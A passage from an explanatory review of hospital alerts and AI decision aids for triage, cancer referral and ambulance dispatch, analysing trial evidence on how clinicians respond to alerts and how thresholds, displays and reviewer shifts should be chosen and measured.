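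Alerts did not improve outcomes overall in the kidney trial, where 21.3% of patients with alerts and 20.9% of those without got worse, needed dialysis or died. At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with alerts died, compared with 8.6% without (p = 0.003). Wilson and colleagues checked whether fluids, drugs or the number of other alerts could explain the difference, and found no explanation. They suggest that alerts may distract clinicians or lead them to act unnecessarily for fear of legal consequences. But the difference in deaths was a secondary result based on 92 deaths, and they regard it as a reason for further research. In *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined a kidney alert with a set of recommended steps for 2,208 patients, and again care changed but outcomes did not.

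The sepsis trial is harder to interpret. The death rate was 3.2% with visible alerts and 3.1% without, yet the adjusted analysis found a 15% lower risk of death with alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). Trials of this kind need adjustment because more patients have visible alerts in the later months. Those months fell during the COVID-19 pandemic, so the estimated benefit depends heavily on how well the statistical model accounts for changes in the patients. Patients on wards with visible alerts also had more cardiac arrest calls, more new dialysis and more infections with *C. difficile*, a bacterium that often spreads after antibiotic treatment.

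### Trials of newer AI warning systems

Newer systems use machine learning instead of a simple rule. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a randomised trial of a machine-learning sepsis alert in a Thai hospital. Among 574 patients with sepsis, the share who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4% (p = 0.04), although the median wait fell by only four minutes. Clinicians treated true cases a little sooner, but these figures don't show how many patients without sepsis they also treated.

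*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026), a Korean study, reports a much larger benefit but can't establish it. The software flagged 2,906 of 35,627 ward patients, and clinicians reassessed or treated 48% of the flagged patients within 24 hours. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the flagged patients they responded to and 2.07% of those they didn't. The researchers grouped patients by whether clinicians responded instead of assigning them at random, so a patient whose heart stopped before anyone came could be counted as an arrest in the group without a response.

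These percentages imply about 46 arrests, or one for every 63 flagged patients. Clinicians were therefore not obviously careless to review only half of the flags, though the software may also have caught other kinds of deterioration.

Another Korean study, *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2026), describes a warning system that was introduced in stages. Among patients with sepsis, the adjusted risk of death was 22% lower with the system. But patients with alerts did not get intensive treatment or stronger antibiotics significantly sooner, so it is harder to credit the alerts for the difference. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the protocol for a planned randomised trial.

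### Do clinicians heed the remaining alerts more?

If false alerts cause people to ignore true ones, removing the false ones should make people respond more often to the rest. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital removed irrelevant drug-interaction alerts.

That fall could happen without any change in how pharmacists respond to alerts. Suppose they accept 70 of 1,000 alerts, an override rate of 93%. If the hospital removes 500 alerts that they always overrode, they will accept 70 of the remaining 500, and the override rate will fall to 86%. To show that people heed true alerts more, researchers would have to compare responses to the same kind of useful alert before and after the others were removed.

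Evidence on grading alerts by severity is no stronger. The 2026 review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* says that single-site studies have found graded alerts and software that suppresses unhelpful ones feasible, but that doesn't show whether doctors miss fewer serious problems.

There is better evidence for making alerts more specific. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto et al., 2023) tested kidney injury alerts for more than 5,000 patients who were taking drugs that could make the injury worse. Doctors stopped significantly more of these drugs when they saw the alert, according to *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (Zoler, 2022). The alert gave doctors a particular decision to reconsider, while the one in the 2021 trial mostly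 notified them of the kidney injury.

### A higher threshold, or no time to look?

A clinician who responds to fewer alerts may be demanding more evidence, or may not be looking at the evidence. Of the two, only inattention lowers d′, a measure of how well the clinician distinguishes true alerts from false ones. Researchers can't tell from override rates whether d′ has fallen. They would need to check whether accepted alerts, as well as overridden ones, were correct, and few do.

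The available evidence suggests that clinicians are often selective about which alerts they override. The clearest case is the intensive-care doctors who overrode nearly all kidney alerts but almost no alerts about older patients. In Ancker and colleagues' study, nurse practitioners were four times as likely as doctors to accept drug alerts from the same software, although both groups accepted fewer than 1% of alerts. Nurse practitioners may have a lower threshold for accepting an alert, or less confidence in their knowledge of drugs. Some hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said poor alerts caused them less fatigue because they had stopped relying on them.

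In the Saudi sepsis trial, doctors and nurses each acknowledged more than 70% of the visible alerts, but only 14% of the patients had a lactate test within 12 hours. Most of the clinicians who didn't order one had apparently seen the alert. They may have judged the test unnecessary, or acknowledged the alert without thinking about it.

Clinicians also mishandle alerts through inattention, which seems to depend on what else is happening at that moment. Ancker and colleagues cite a simulation in which clinicians under time pressure mishandled some alerts by clicking automatically. They also cite a review of patient records in which experts identified inappropriate overrides of interaction alerts for warfarin, a blood thinner. The only factor associated with these overrides was the number of less important alerts shown at the same time. This is the most direct sign that less important alerts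 cause clinicians to miss important ones, though it comes from one small observational study.

Timing matters for the same reason. One person interviewed about alerts that appear when someone opens a patient's record said, "I intend to view their chart with a very specific goal". That person might have acted on the same alert ten minutes later, with no change in threshold. Ancker and colleagues found that busier clinicians didn't accept fewer alerts, but this is little evidence about such moments, because they measured workload by patients and visits per year and had no data on interruptions or time pressure.

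## Do AI recommendations change who gets urgent care or a referral?

Hospital alerts usually don't specify what the clinician should do. Other tools recommend the escalation itself, such as how soon an emergency patient should see a doctor or which caller should get the next ambulance. These tools can often recommend less urgency as well as more. Escalating one patient may also take a bed, appointment or ambulance that someone else needs.

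### Fewer urgent ratings, fewer missed critical patients

In most American emergency departments, a nurse rates each patient from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Patients rated 1 or 2 see a doctor within minutes, those rated 4 or 5 often go to a separate fast-track area, and those rated 3 tend to wait longest. ACEP Now's *data driven approach yields new approach for emergency department triage* (2023) reports that 50% to 70% of patients are rated 3. It also cites a study of 5.3 million visits in which nurses gave a 1 or 2 to only 66% of the patients who needed life-stabilising treatment.

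Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care*, compared 174,648 visits to three emergency departments in the 180 days before and after each one installed an AI triage aide. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026) describe how the aide works in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*. From the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, medical problems and how they arrived, the software estimates three probabilities: that the patient will die in hospital or need intensive care, will need emergency surgery, or will be admitted. If either of the first two is above a set threshold, the software recommends triage level 1 or 2. Otherwise, the probability of admission determines whether it recommends level 3, 4 or 5.

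Within seconds, the nurse sees the recommended level and a short written explanation. The nurse then says whether they agree and chooses a level, which can differ from the recommendation.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High urgency (levels 1 and 2) | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| Middle (level 3) | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| Low urgency (levels 4 and 5) | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
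| Critical-care patients rated high | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| Emergency-surgery patients rated high | 41.2% | 39.2% |

The share of critical-care patients rated high rose from 78.8% to 83.1%, which could not have happened if the nurses had only become less willing to give high ratings. Assuming that 5% of visits involved critical care, the overall drop in high ratings would have lowered that share to about 76% if the nurses' ability to distinguish these patients from others had not changed. Under the same assumption, the rise implies that this ability, measured by d′, increased from about 1.5 to 1.7.

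For emergency surgery, a change in the nurses' threshold for giving a high rating is enough to explain the figures. These patients are rare, so the overall share of high ratings is close to the false-alarm rate. Using that share gives a d′ of about 0.4 both before and after the aide was introduced. The nurses gave fewer high ratings and caught slightly fewer surgical patients. The difference of two percentage points could be chance, but the figures show no sign that the aide helped nurses recognise these patients.

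### How much of the change was due to the aide?

A before-and-after comparison also includes everything else that changed. The departments had 7,840 more visits in the second period, and if all the extra patients had mild problems, the share of high ratings would have fallen without any nurse changing a decision. But the number of low ratings rose by 12,366, so even in this extreme case, about 4,500 patients who would previously have been rated 3 were rated 4 or 5.

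Seasonal differences could also distort the comparison. The study compares the 180 days before each department installed the aide with the 180 days after, so the two periods cover roughly opposite halves of the year. The first department installed it in May 2021, so its "before" period includes a pandemic winter. The departments installed it at different times over almost two years, which helps, but three departments are too few to average out such differences. If critically ill patients were more obviously ill in the second period, nurses would have caught more of them without AI.

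The rating may also influence the outcome used to check it. A doctor who sees a patient marked as urgent may be more willing to send that patient to intensive care, which would make the rating look correct. The share of critical patients rated high also doesn't measure how many of the others moved from level 3 to level 4 or 5, where a mistake could be more dangerous.

The software's maker funded the study, and the diagnostics companies Danaher and Radiometer employ some of the people who wrote the follow-up. These ties make an independent trial desirable, especially since the researchers had many outcomes to choose from. They don't justify dismissing the counts, which include an unfavourable result for surgery.

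In *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), nurses who often agreed with the software generally did better than the software alone, while those who seldom agreed did worse. A nurse who always agreed would do exactly as well as the software, so the first group must have been good at choosing when to disagree. Taylor and colleagues accept that these nurses may simply have been more skilled, so the result doesn't show that nurses should agree more. To find out whether agreement helps, researchers would have to randomly assign which nurses get the software or are encouraged to follow it.

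Boğa (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, randomly assigned 18,000 patients in a busy emergency department to AI-supported triage or one of two conventional systems. The odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with AI than with the conventional Manchester system. That is a surprisingly large benefit from sorting patients differently, and the result needs repeating elsewhere. The trial compared whole triage systems, so it can't show how a recommendation changes a nurse's decision.

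### Referring patients for suspected cancer

British general practitioners (GPs) can refer a patient with suspected cancer to see a specialist within two weeks. National guidance is based on a 3% risk threshold, which amounts to treating a missed cancer as about 32 times as bad as a needless referral.

In *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022) gave 157 GPs 20 written cases of possible bowel cancer. The GPs estimated each patient's risk and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to refer. They then saw an algorithm's risk estimate, such as 4 in 100, with no advice about what to do, and could revise both answers.

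The GPs changed their referral rating in 26% of the 3,140 responses. In 3% they switched sides entirely, 47 times from referring to not referring and 48 times the other way. Counting every change, however small, 481 were away from referral and 327 towards it. (Other figures in the paper imply the opposite balance, but "likely" ratings fell from 2,177 to 2,122 and "unlikely" ones rose from 545 to 637, which fits the first version.)

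The GPs were nonetheless more likely to change their referral ratings when the algorithm's risk estimate was higher than their own. Their estimate was lower than the algorithm's in 714 responses and higher in 2,211. If nearly all the changes followed the algorithm, GPs became more willing to refer after about 46% of their lower estimates and less willing after only 22% of their higher ones. Referral ratings fell overall because the higher estimates were three times as common. One GP wrote, "Low likelihood on the algorithm doesn't really influence if I change my answers".

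GPs seem to have been this cautious even though they largely believed the algorithm. In the responses where the referral rating changed, they moved their risk estimates about 80% of the way to the algorithm's figure, whether it was higher or lower than theirs. They may also have been right to keep referring after many of the lower figures, because a risk estimate that falls from 20% to 8%, for example, is still well above the 3% threshold. Even the GPs who became less inclined to refer ended with an average estimate of 7.6%.

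The share of decisions that fitted the 3% threshold rose from 63% to 68%, counting "uncertain" as wrong. Most of the GPs probably didn't know about that threshold, since only four of the 94 who left comments mentioned it.

A second experiment, in which 200 other GPs each assessed nine cases, found a shift in the same direction. *Determinants of Physicians' Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm* (Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues, 2025) reports 268 moves away from referral and 176 towards it. But the number of responses in which GPs were likely or highly likely to refer fell only from 1,168 to 1,156. "Uncertain" responses fell from 291 to 236, while those in which GPs were unlikely to refer rose from 341 to 408. The algorithm mostly helped undecided GPs decide against referral, and few who had intended to refer changed their minds.

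The researchers also asked these GPs how bad each kind of error was. Nearly all considered a missed cancer worse than a needless referral, by an average of 61.5 points on a 100-point scale. The median GP would accept 33 referrals of patients without cancer to find one with it. If that describes the most doubtful patients a GP would refer, it implies a threshold of 2.9%, almost exactly the official one. (If it describes the average referral, the threshold would be lower.)

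GPs who thought misses were especially serious were more inclined to refer, and seeing the algorithm's estimate didn't significantly weaken the influence of that view. An ideal reviewer would respond to a risk estimate in roughly the same way. The GPs' views of harms and benefits to themselves or their practice did not predict their referrals, but the cases were written, so the GPs faced no lawsuits or hospital complaints about unnecessary referrals.

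### Do unaided judgments change too?

An algorithm could have a lasting effect if people learn from its estimates and apply what they learned when it isn't available. In the 2022 experiment, the GPs judged ten cases in one session and ten more at least a day later. The estimates they made before seeing the algorithm's figure for each patient differed from that figure by an average of 17.3 percentage points in the first session and 15.7 in the second.

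That improvement is small, and some of it may come from practice at putting numbers on risk, since all the GPs saw the algorithm and there was no group to compare them with. But several GPs wrote that they had learned how much particular symptoms mattered. The analysis covered the GPs' risk estimates but not whether their unaided referrals changed. These GPs mostly overestimated risk, so one who learned from the algorithm might eventually refer fewer low-risk patients without consulting it.

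### An alert that recognised more cardiac arrests

Emergency dispatchers have a minute or two to decide from what a caller says whether someone's heart has stopped. If they recognise a cardiac arrest, they can tell the caller how to start chest compressions. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested software in Copenhagen that analysed calls second by second and alerted the dispatcher when it detected a likely arrest.

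The software recognised 85.0% of all cardiac arrests and the dispatchers 77.5%. The researchers then randomly showed or hid the alert on calls the software had flagged. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 confirmed arrests (93.1%) when they saw the alert, and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they didn't (p = 0.15). They took an average of 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups.

The main reason is that dispatchers had little room to improve. The comparison included only arrests the software had flagged, and dispatchers recognised more than nine in ten of those on their own. The software and the dispatchers evidently found many of the same calls easy, so the software added much less than its higher sensitivity would suggest. The trial was also too small to rule out a useful benefit. The difference of 2.6 percentage points is compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of almost 7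 points.

Dispatchers still failed to recognise 22 arrests with the alert on their screen. They had some reason to ignore it, because only 17.8% of the software's alerts were correct, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' own suspicions. If dispatchers in both groups had seen and obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with a full cardiac-arrest response, or 28 extra ambulances for each extra arrest recognised. Obeying every alert would therefore have been worthwhile if failing to recognise an arrest was more than 28 times as bad as sending an ambulance needlessly.

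Many people would accept that trade for a cardiac arrest. Blomberg and colleagues say they should have given the dispatchers more training, and recommend making the software more specific. They excluded false alerts from the analysis after randomising the calls, so they can't say whether the alerts made dispatchers send more ambulances to people without an arrest. Without that information, the trial can't show whether the dispatchers' threshold moved. Dispatchers could also have applied what they learned from the alerts to calls without one, which would make the two groups more alike.

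### Choosing who gets the only ambulance

*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer trial, which covered 1,245 occasions in two Swedish regions when one ambulance became free and a dispatcher had to choose between at least two waiting patients. Nurses had already judged that all these patients needed an ambulance but not an emergency response. On a random half of occasions, software marked the patient it rated most at risk. The dispatcher discussed the choice with the nurses and could send the ambulance to someone else.

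The advice changed which patient got the ambulance first. Dispatchers sent it to the patient the software recommended 80.9% of the time when they could see the recommendation and 54.0% when they couldn't. They also decided faster when they could see it, taking a median of 96 seconds instead of 202.

The evidence that dispatchers chose better with the software is much weaker. Ambulance crews later measured the patients' vital signs, which the researchers turned into a standard score of how ill each patient was. The first ambulance went to the sickest patient, or one tied for sickest, 68.3% of the time with the software and 62.5% without it (p = 0.047). Choosing at random would have achieved 55.7%, and always following the software 72.2%. Spangler and colleagues warn that the result is so close to the conventional significance threshold that a different random seed for filling in missing data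 could make it non-significant. The group with advice also had more occasions (660 against 585), possibly because dispatchers who got no advice tried again.

Vital signs are a good check in one respect, because the software wasn't trained to predict them and sending an ambulance first is less likely to affect them than to affect a later decision such as hospital admission.

Dispatchers followed the software's advice about as often when its confidence was low as when it was high. They followed 81.7% of the red marks, which meant high confidence, and 80.3% of the orange marks, which meant low confidence. Always following the software would have put the sickest patient first 78.5% of the time with red marks and 67.4% of the time with orange ones. A person who combined the advice well with their own judgment would have overruled the orange marks more often.

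Compliance did not change significantly over nearly four years. The estimated odds of following the software fell by 2% a month (p = 0.07). If real, that decline would take compliance from about 81% to 77% in a year, so the trial does not rule out a slow loss of interest. Dispatchers also did not get better at choosing without the software.

Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, found only two randomised trials in this field between 2021 and August 2026. They judged one to be at high risk of bias and had some concerns about the other.

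### What scarcity does to the threshold

The Swedish dispatchers may have followed the advice more readily because they had to send the ambulance to someone anyway, so accepting the software's choice didn't require an extra one. In Copenhagen, each accepted alert could commit an ambulance and a vehicle carrying a doctor, which gave dispatchers a reason to reject alerts they doubted.

Scarcity also changes the calculation behind p*, because sending help to one patient can delay it for another. Suppose p* is 4.8%, as in the running example, and one ambulance is free for two patients with risks of 10% and 6%. Both risks are above the threshold, so the dispatcher needs to know which is higher. Adding 3 percentage points to both estimates wouldn't change the order, so an AI aid can help here only by ranking the patients more accurately.

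Something similar may have happened in the American emergency departments. The three departments together rated about 126 patients a day as high both before and after, although total visits rose by 9%. If nurses give high ratings to roughly as many patients as the department can see at once, a better aid will change which patients get them but not how many. More of the critical patients would then get a high rating while the total stayed the same, as Taylor and colleagues found. The match between the two totals could also be a coincidence, since the study didn't measure how many urgent places were free.

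The shortage is less visible to GPs. A needless referral takes up an appointment that another patient could have used, but the GP never meets that patient. GPs who saw more harm to the health service or society from referring were less inclined to refer, but concern for the patient in front of them had a stronger influence.

It also matters whether the tool can recommend less urgency. The Copenhagen alert could only encourage a stronger response. The triage software and the cancer algorithm could encourage a stronger or weaker one, and escalation fell somewhat with both. In the GP experiments, it probably fell because most GPs' initial risk estimates were higher than the algorithm's. An accurate risk estimate will tend to reduce escalation among people who overestimate risk and increase it among people who underestimate it, even if they all consider misses much worse than false alarms.

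A wrong recommendation to lower urgency harms the patient, while the hospital gains from treating patients faster. The median visit was 19 minutes shorter after the triage aide was introduced, and Levin and colleagues attribute about 16 of those minutes to the aide. They estimate that the three departments' operating margin rose by $12.6 million if most of their costs are fixed, but by only $0.9 million if costs rise with every visit. If the first estimate is right, a hospital has a strong financial reason to welcome low urgency ratings. It would be wise to check what happens to patients whom the software moves from level 3 to level 4, and how many critical patients are placed in levels 1 and 2.

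## How should the aide's threshold and display be chosen, and the human shift measured?

Anyone who installs a triage aide has to choose how readily it flags cases and what the reviewer sees. The setting at which the aide performs best by itself may not be the best choice, because a flag has no effect until a reviewer acts on it, and reviewers respond differently to different settings.

Suppose 200 of a clinic's 10,000 cases are real problems, and a reviewer sees only the cases that the aide flags. One aide flags 95% of the problems, but it also flags so many harmless cases that the reviewer accepts only 60% of its true flags. Together they find 57% of the problems (95% × 60%), or 114. Another aide flags only 80% of the problems, but the reviewer accepts 90% of its true flags, so together they find 72%, or 144.

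The result depends on the assumed 60% and 90%. The two pairs would find equally many problems if the reviewer accepted 76% of the first aide's true flags. If the two aides are B and A from the running example, an ideal reviewer with a d′ of 2 would accept 87% of B's true flags and 97% of A's. That reviewer would find 165 problems with B and 156 with A, though B would also cause about 330 more false alarms. So the clinic can't tell which aide will find more problems until it measures how its own reviewers respond.

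An accurate aide may also not improve a skilled reviewer's work. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) tested software that marks arousals (brief awakenings) in sleep recordings. Judged against expert consensus, the software did about as well as a human scorer. But scorers who used it did no better on average than scorers working alone, and its marks included many false positives.

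### Fitting the threshold to the user and the task

Reasoning alone can't settle which setting suits which user. Gadala and colleagues give the example of a collision alert for drivers. Novices often miss signs of danger, which favors giving them a more sensitive alert than experts. But they may also brake suddenly at false alarms that an expert would ignore, which favors a less sensitive one.

In the experiment, 47 people, mostly students, corrected spelling mistakes in four passages with a simulated spell-checker that highlighted suspicious words. Each person edited one easy and one difficult passage with a sensitive setting, and one of each with a more specific setting. The two settings made the same total number of errors, but the sensitive one highlighted more correct words and missed fewer mistakes.

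On average, the setting hardly mattered. In the easy passages, people left 6.8 errors with the sensitive setting and 7.5 with the specific one. In the difficult passages, they left 11.6 and 12.0, respectively. But in the easy passages, the better editors left 30% fewer errors with the sensitive setting, while the weaker editors did better with the specific one. In the difficult passages, the weaker editors did better with the sensitive setting, and the setting made almost no difference to the better editors.

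The evidence for the reversal in the easy passages is weak. The reversal was statistically significant in only one of the eight tests of how ability and setting combine (p = 0.040), and that test ranked people by the same errors the experiment counted. When Gadala and colleagues ranked people by a separate dictation test, the pattern was no longer significant (p = 0.098). The evidence that the best setting depends on ability and difficulty together is stronger, with significant results in three of four tests. The experiment counted both kinds of error equally, so it doesn't show which setting a hospital should give a novice radiologist.

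Letting users choose their own setting doesn't solve the problem. Thirty-five of the participants preferred one setting, but they were not significantly more likely to prefer the one they had done better with. Gadala and colleagues cite a study in which people moved the threshold in the wrong direction about 30% of the time, and another in which people who chose their own settings made less accurate decisions than people with fixed ones. It would be safer for a clinic to try two or three settings with its own reviewers and choose the one with the lowest total cost of misses and false alarms.

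### Judging the case before seeing the aide

A clinic can also ask reviewers to record a judgment before they see the aide's output. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested this with people who had no medical training. In each condition they looked at 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a cancer that Kunar had added. Red boxes marked the cancer in 60 of those 100 images and the wrong spot in 20, and the other 20 had no box. Boxes also appeared on 225 of the 900 images without cancer.

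In one experiment, 20 people worked in two ways. They either saw the boxes immediately, or answered first, then saw the boxes and answered again. Answering first reduced misses from 29% to 21% and did not significantly change false alarms. Most of the improvement came from cancers where the box was in the wrong place. When the box was in the right place, misses rose from 6% to 11%, possibly because people were reluctant to abandon their first answer.

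The overall gain therefore depends on how often the aide is wrong, and these boxes marked only 60% of the cancers correctly. If they had marked 90% correctly and people had responded to each kind of box as before, answering first would have caused about two or three more misses per hundred cancers, depending on how Kunar averaged the miss rates. Answering first also made people more willing to report a cancer, with no detectable overall change in d′. People spent only 1.3 seconds on the first look and half a second on the second, so radiologists who search an image properly may respond differently.

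Making the aide optional worked less well. In another experiment, people who could ask for the boxes after their first answer did so only 34% of the time. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the boxes appeared automatically, although their false alarms fell from 30% to 17%.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gives another reason to expect people to defend a first answer. In 206 initial disagreements between 27 people and an AI, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer, after adjustment for whether the AI was right. This doesn't show that recording an answer first made people resist the AI, because confident people might have resisted it just as much without recording one.

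*Beyond AI advice* proposes a procedure that doesn't require anyone to change their mind. One person and the AI judge the case separately, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. Using data from ten earlier experiments, it calculates that this procedure would have been more accurate than giving people AI advice in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall. When the AI was right and the person was wrong, people who received the AI's advice adopted it only 34% of the time, while the tiebreaker sided with the AI 71% of the time.

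When the AI was wrong, accuracy was 12 points lower with a tiebreaker than with ordinary advice, because the tiebreaker often made the same mistake. Tiebreaking also needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. If the stronger reviewer and aide B judged cases independently, they would disagree about a third of the time, mostly over B's false flags.

### Showing less of the score

A display can also hide part of what the AI calculates. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) gave 149 American loan specialists, averaging 12 years' experience, real loan applications to approve or deny. An AI estimated each applicant's chance of repaying on time. The specialists saw the estimate as a number, only whether it was above or below a cut-off, or nothing from the AI.

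They were right 74% of the time when they saw only whether the estimate was above or below 50%. This was 4 percentage points better than with the full number and 6 points better than with no AI. They also decided about three seconds faster than with the full number.

Less information can produce better decisions when people give the AI too little weight. Suppose the AI puts an applicant's chance of repaying at 55%, and the specialist is doubtful. The specialist may well deny the loan after seeing "55", but seeing only "above 50" is a stronger reason to approve, because the chance could then be anywhere from 50% to 100%. An ideal reviewer would always do at least as well with the exact number.

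With cut-offs of 30% and 70%, accuracy fell to 69% and 67%, about the same as with no AI. The 70% cut-off resembles an aide tuned to avoid misses, because it warned about any applicant with more than a 30% chance of not repaying. But the specialists earned 10 cents for each correct decision of either kind, so this setting was too cautious for the task. In Dreyfuss and Hoong's theory, the best cut-off is usually close to the point where someone relying on the AI alone would change their decision. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, that point is a 4.8% risk, but the experiment only tested the case where both errors were equally bad.

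The specialists also had no useful information that the AI lacked. Following the AI every time would have given 82% accuracy, so anything that made them follow it more was likely to help. A radiologist who knows a patient's symptoms may have good reasons to disagree with the AI, and hiding the score makes it harder to tell a strong recommendation from a marginal one.

### Automating the confident cases

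If people do worse than the AI when it is confident and better when it is unsure, it may be best to give them only the uncertain cases. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) tested this with fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. They first asked 1,501 Americans to judge whether statements were true, showing them GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each was true and letting them search the web. People did better than the AI when its estimate was between 33% and 69%, and worse outside that range. When the estimate was 50%, they were right 62% of the time.

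The researchers then compared five designs with about 2,000 new participants. The table adds the AI's accuracy if it had decided every case.

| Design | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| People decide without AI | 68.9% |
| People decide, seeing the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide, seeing one of three probability levels | 72.5% |
| AI decides every case | 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without AI | 74.7% |
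| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its probability | 74.9% |

Automating the cases where the AI was confident gave the best results and cut the average time people spent per statement from 45 to 20 seconds. Showing people the AI's probability in the remaining cases made no significant difference, since the probability gives them little information when the AI is uncertain. The three-level display did no better than the full probability, whereas the yes-or-no signal in the loan experiment did, possibly because these participants could find information that the AI didn't have.

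People's main mistake was trusting their own information too much. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their underuse of the AI's information would have raised it by only 0.1 points. An earlier study led by Agarwal found that radiologists instead gave too little weight to the AI and did not overrate themselves. Training that works for amateurs may therefore not work for professionals.

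With a better AI, the best design leaves fewer decisions to people. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a more recent model, it would give people 13.9% of the statements instead of 45.5%. Its predicted accuracy is 86.7%, compared with 86.4% for the AI alone. If people made every decision while seeing the AI's probability, predicted accuracy would be 83.0%. These predictions assume people would respond to a given probability the same way whichever AI produced it.

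All these figures treat a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. By that measure, an AI that gives a case a 20% chance of being a real problem is confident, because clearing such cases would be right 80% of the time. But if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, clearing 100 such cases would do as much harm as 400 false alarms, while escalating them all would cause 80. People should then judge the cases with a risk around 4.8%, rather than those around 50%.

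The range also shouldn't be too wide. In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) simulated systems that automate cases above an upper threshold and below a lower one and send the rest to people. Beyond a certain point, sending more cases to people brought almost no improvement. Someone would still have to check a sample of the cases the software clears automatically.

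### Measuring how far people move

To measure how an aide changes escalation, a clinic needs to know what reviewers would have decided without it. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses a common method, recording a person's judgment and confidence before and after they see the AI's advice. But asking for the first judgment may change the final one, as it did in Kunar's experiment. If reviewers will normally see the aide's output straight away, it is better to hide the output on randomly chosen cases and compare those with the rest.

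The form should also let reviewers say they are unsure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that AI advice reduced the share of questions on which people withheld judgment by about 16 percentage points. A form with only "yes" and "no" would have hidden that change. If reviewers rate the risk of each case from 0 to 100, the clinic can also see shifts too small to change a decision.

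Next, the clinic should calculate hit and false-alarm rates separately for flagged and cleared cases. In the table's invented example, the aide flagged 100 real problems and 200 harmless cases, and cleared 50 real problems and 200 harmless cases. The reviewers judged every case both with the aide's output hidden and with it shown.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged cases, output hidden | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
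| Flagged cases, output shown | 84% | 35% | 1.38 | −0.30 |
| Cleared cases, output hidden | 50% | 15% | 1.04 | 0.52 |
| Cleared cases, output shown | 30% | 7% | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| All cases, output hidden | 63% | 17.5% | 1.28 | 0.30 |
| All cases, output shown | 66% | 21% | 1.22 | 0.20 |

Reviewers needed much less evidence to escalate cases the aide flagged (c fell by 0.46) and much more to escalate cases it cleared (c rose by 0.48). These shifts almost cancelled out, so c fell by only 0.10 across all cases, which makes the aide's effect look much smaller than it was. Discrimination hardly changed in either group. To judge whether the shifts are too large or too small, the clinic can compare them with those an ideal reviewer would make, given the aide's sensitivity and specificity in ordinary use.

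The number of real problems limits how precise these estimates can be. With 50 problems among the cleared cases, the rise of 0.48 in c has a margin of error of about 0.3. A change in d′ would have to exceed about 0.6 to be distinguishable from chance, so this test could easily miss a harmful loss of attention.

Small groups also cause trouble when someone finds every problem or none, because d′ can't be calculated from a rate of 100% or 0%. Kunar used a standard correction that replaces 0% with 1/(2n) and 100% with 1 − 1/(2n), where n is the number of cases. Someone who finds all 20 problems in one group then gets a hit rate of 97.5%, while someone who finds all 60 in another gets 99.2%. If their false-alarm rates are the same, the second person's d′ is 0.43 higher, even though both found every problem.

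### Checking cases that nobody escalated

Real problems are often so rare that collecting 50 would take a clinic a long time. In breast screening with a base rate of 0.66%, finding 50 cancers would require about 7,600 examinations. The clinic can add test cases whose answers it already knows. Kunar cites a study in which researchers inserted a known cancer into trained readers' ordinary work, and the readers missed it 30% of the time.

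Adding test cases changes the base rate. For example, adding 50 known cancers to 10,000 screening examinations raises the cancer rate from 0.66% to about 1.2%. If the aide gets most of the added cases wrong, reviewers may miss an unusual number of them or learn to distrust the aide. The test cases' answers also have to be right. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent errors and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

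Test cases cover only known kinds of problem, and the aide may be missing another kind. The clinic should therefore also have someone review a random sample of the cases the aide cleared without knowing what the aide or the first reviewer decided.

If a share r of all cleared cases are real problems, the chance that a random sample of n cleared cases contains none is (1 − r)ⁿ. With r at 0.2% and n at 1,500, that chance is 5%. So if the clinic checks a random sample of 1,500 cleared cases and finds no problems, it can be 95% confident that r is below about 0.2%. (This limit is roughly 3/n.) The limit rises to about 0.32% if the clinic finds one problem and about 0.42% if it finds two.

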